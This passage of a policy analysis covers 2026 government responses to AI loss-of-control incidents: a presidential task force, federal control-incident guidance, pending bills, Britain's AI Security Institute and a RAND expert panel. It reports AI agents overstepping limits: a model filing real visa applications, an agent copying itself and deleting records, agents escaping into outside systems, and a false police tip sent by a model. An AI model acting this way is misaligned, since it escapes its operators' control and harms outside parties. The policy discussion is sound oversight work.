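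The Force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, or until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks. Of the report's three subjects, "model control and accountability" is the closest to loss of control. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

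The Force already had its first case, in which an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website across May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy would not load, so it found and used the real form. The department processed none of the applications. Anthropic reported the episode to the government and disclosed it in October, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

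The Force responded by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately, and it put Michael in charge of designing a way to do so. Its leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they cited no law requiring notification. The charter includes only the question of whether there should be one. The threat is still somewhat credible because the same administration had taken two Anthropic models offline in June with an export order.

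Michael's system is supposed to cover hacks, breaches and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). An office that receives all of these will need to pick out the few cases in which a model has escaped. The Force has not publicly named an official to take urgent calls or announced an emergency procedure.

Hindustan Times reports that Rep. Lori Trahan criticized the Force for lacking a durable strategy backed by Congress. The criticism is fair, because a president created the Force and a later one could abolish it. But the Force can bring the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the consumer regulator into one meeting, and nobody was clearly responsible for doing that before.

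The Justice Department set up its own task force on October 13 and announced it on November 5. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force will coordinate investigations, advise on prosecutions and be the department's main contact for the Super Intelligence Force. This may help FBI agents who don't know which prosecutor to ask about an AI case. The task force is less useful when there is no suspect, because the memorandum that created it is about people and governments that misuse AI.

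### The new federal definition

The most useful federal document for loss of control is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST's CAISI, the National Security Agency and CISA published on October 16. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It also covers near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one.

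The 40 copies would meet this definition, because the agent copied itself and deleted the records without instructions. They would not meet it if an employee had authorized the copying. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the agencies identify copying model weights as a particular concern. The agencies also advise companies to restart an agent only when their leaders are satisfied with the remaining risk.

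Under the practices, developers should notify the government, but compliance is voluntary, and the guidance is mainly for organizations that train or test agents. The co-founder of Mitiga, a cloud security company, argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that this leaves out the victims. Neither Hugging Face nor the operator of Australia's Medicare portal was testing the agents that broke into their systems. He sells security to potential victims, but he is right about the omission. The agencies could correct it with a short companion guide on what victims should save and whom they should call.

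### Congress after the elections

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November 2026. Giella (2026) recalls in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so any new emergency power will probably need his support or that of many Republicans.

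Bills that do not pass by January 3 expire with the old Congress. No committee had begun amending or voting on the two bills that would do most for whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast, although one had been in committee since May 2025. The three halt bills were also pending.

A serious objection to the FRONTIER Act is that it could override state reporting laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that on November 19 Trahan proposed a version that would remove this objection by overriding only state laws with weaker protections than its own. She had not yet published the bill's text, and it was unclear whether her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, would support the change.

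Kornbluh describes a newer framework from Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, that would give technical and security agencies six months to set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. Loss of control would be one of the hazards. The framework could supply the threshold that RAND found missing if it also specified the levels at which officials should respond.

Another bill, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have government-assigned testers examine models before release or broad internal use, and would require companies to report safety incidents. The testing would have to happen early enough in development to catch a model like the one in the Wasil scenario, which was dangerous before anyone outside the company used it.

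California may act first. Kornbluh reports that experts commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended requiring developers to prove they can shut down their models and giving the state power to order a dangerous model stopped. California's reporting law contains neither measure, and in December both were still only recommendations.

Bill Gates is skeptical of the whole discussion. Giella quotes him saying that AI systems cannot yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist being shut down, and he prefers mandatory monitoring. The July breach supports him on both points. But creating a legal power takes years, so governments would be too late if they waited until a system could do these things.

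### AISI and the missing British bill

Britain acted before the United States, announcing £100 million in April 2023 for a taskforce on the most powerful AI models. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November, at the Bletchley Park summit. The institute could hire technical staff and test models, but it had no legal power to demand access to them.

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ministers said it would focus on serious dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It remained interested in loss of control, and later paid for the CLTR observatory. AISI's basic purpose has changed less through its renamings than CAISI's has.

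Legislation to support it has moved much more slowly. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that a bill would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make AISI more independent of ministers.

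Both changes would have helped in an emergency, because AISI could have insisted on seeing a model and ministers would have found it harder to suppress an unwelcome result. But ministers did not introduce a bill. During 2025 they began to discuss a broader one that would also cover copyright, and then postponed it to a later session of Parliament. A narrow bill on a few frontier developers would probably have been easier to pass than one that also had to settle a copyright dispute between musicians and technology companies.

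The government's AI update of September 7, 2026, listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A single regulator would give developers one place to report an escape. But the committee was concerned with human rights across all uses of AI, so a bill that followed its advice might not include emergency powers.

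The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill became a partial substitute. If it passes with the government's October clause on AI incidents, British law will recognize a loss of control over an AI agent but will not yet give anyone the power to respond.

### Whether the institutes made a difference

A government may adopt a measure that a think tank proposed without getting the idea from the think tank. The evidence that a proposal influenced a measure is stronger if the proposal came first, officials cited it and the wording matches, and weaker if the July 2026 breach would explain the measure just as well.

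Some of the proposals were published too late to have influenced the policies they resemble. The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, a week before RAND's report and four months before the one from CNAS. The plan already included an AI-ISAC and revised playbooks. Egan and colleagues call it an "ambitious foundation", and several of their recommendations are advice on how to carry it out. The 2024 papers by Harris and colleagues and by Wasil and colleagues could have influenced the plan, but the White House also received more than 10,000 public comments on it, so the origin of any one idea is hard to trace.

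The October practices have the clearest history. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST presented them as progress on the Action Plan and said that they built on its May workshop. Raunak and Cihon's slides for that workshop, *AI Incident Management* (2026), quote the plan's passage on incident response. NIST had therefore started work two months before the breach. The breach probably explains why the practices concentrate on training and testing, since that is where OpenAI's agents escaped.

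The practices take little of their wording from RAND. Under RAND's definition, control is lost when human oversight fails, whatever the cause. The federal definition of a control incident requires an agent to act without instructions, and it excludes actions directed by a hacker. If a hacker hijacked an agent and nobody could then stop it, RAND would call this a loss of control, but the hijacking would not count as a control incident. Officials using different definitions could therefore disagree about whether they had an emergency.

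The accord's outside evaluators resemble the auditors that Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024, but those auditors would have worked for the government, whereas the accord lets companies choose their evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised embedded evaluators earlier that month, after both disclosed break-ins by their own models. Those incidents and promises explain the accord better than the 2024 proposal does.

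The Super Intelligence Force has a similar history. Egan and colleagues had proposed a working group with different leaders that would report regularly to Congress. Trump chose the intelligence director to lead the Force and had it report to himself and his chief of staff. In his announcement, quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, he presented the Force as the next step after the accord. About a month earlier, after the breach became public, he had said he would create a task force.

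The Force demanded immediate disclosure soon after Anthropic published the visa applications. Hoefer notes that researchers had argued for years that AI governance should learn from accidents and near misses. The proposals may have helped by giving officials a ready-made request, but officials probably made it when they did because of Anthropic's disclosure.

In Britain, CLTR's first guide, published in August 2023, came too late to prompt the creation of AISI, because the taskforce that became AISI already existed. CLTR more plausibly influenced the October 2026 clause, which covers a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, because it had asked for incident reporting in 2024 and 2025. But ministers proposed the clause three months after the breach, which may have prompted it. MPs had already raised AI failures in February and June, so at least Parliament's interest did not depend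 on the breach. The observatory is the strongest British case for think-tank influence, because AISI paid CLTR to build it.

### RAND's panel of 24 experts

For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their views in light of the group's. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, 24 participants based in the United States who worked on AI technology or policy assessed how desirable and feasible 11 categories of legal and policy measures were.

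The panel rated most categories as uncertain on both counts, and its doubts about feasibility grew during the study.

| Panel's view | Categories | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most promising | Incentives to find and disclose risks | The Force demanded disclosure and planned a reporting system, but offered no clear reward or legal protection |
| Most promising | Voluntary safety standards | Federal agencies published the October practices, and six companies signed the accord |
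| Least promising | Mandatory audits | No federal law; the accord's audits are voluntary |
| Least promising | Mandatory safety standards | No federal law |
| Least promising | Government-imposed restrictions on actors | No general power, but the June export order restricted Anthropic |

The ranking fits Washington's actions quite well, with the June export order as the main exception. The experts also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years, and that progress might have to come from states and companies instead. California and New York have since passed reporting laws, and companies have invited outside evaluators.

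Even if the panel's ranking accurately predicts what governments will adopt, that isn't evidence of what would stop an escaped AI system. The panel considered feasibility, so a measure that politicians find easy would rank well and also be more likely to be adopted. Mandatory audits may be politically difficult and still work better than voluntary ones.

The study also dealt with how to make a catastrophe less likely by changing developers' incentives, and it covered bioweapons and cyberattacks as well as loss of control. A halt order is for use after prevention has failed. The panel's low opinion of restrictions is therefore some evidence about the politics of such a power, but very little about whether it would work when used.

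The panel was so small that each participant made up about 4 percent of it. Trump revoked the 2023 order during the same two months, which may have made the experts more doubtful about federal action. None of them knew about the Hugging Face breach, and RAND did not publish the results until March 2026. A new panel might rate mandatory measures as more feasible, particularly since the elections.

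The events of 2026 partly tested the panel's favorite category. According to TechRadar's contributor from Mitiga, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorized actions by their agents between July and October, though no federal law required them to. About half affected someone outside the company. This supports the panel's view that disclosure can work without a mandate.

But the disclosures were often slow. One of Anthropic's models sent its false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18, and the company took 72 days to notice. Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by one of its Gemini models. Better incentives to look for incidents might have shortened both delays. The Force's threats could have the opposite effect, because a company that looks harder will find more incidents to admit. Hoefer adds that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor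 as much as anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

Romanosky and colleagues suggest two remedies, well-structured disclosure programs and legal safe harbors. A safe harbor protects researchers from lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. It would suit outsiders like the German researcher who found that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face in May, since he might reasonably worry about being sued for investigating. Congress had not passed a safe harbor by December 2026, although it would cost almost nothing and would not require any company to stop a model.
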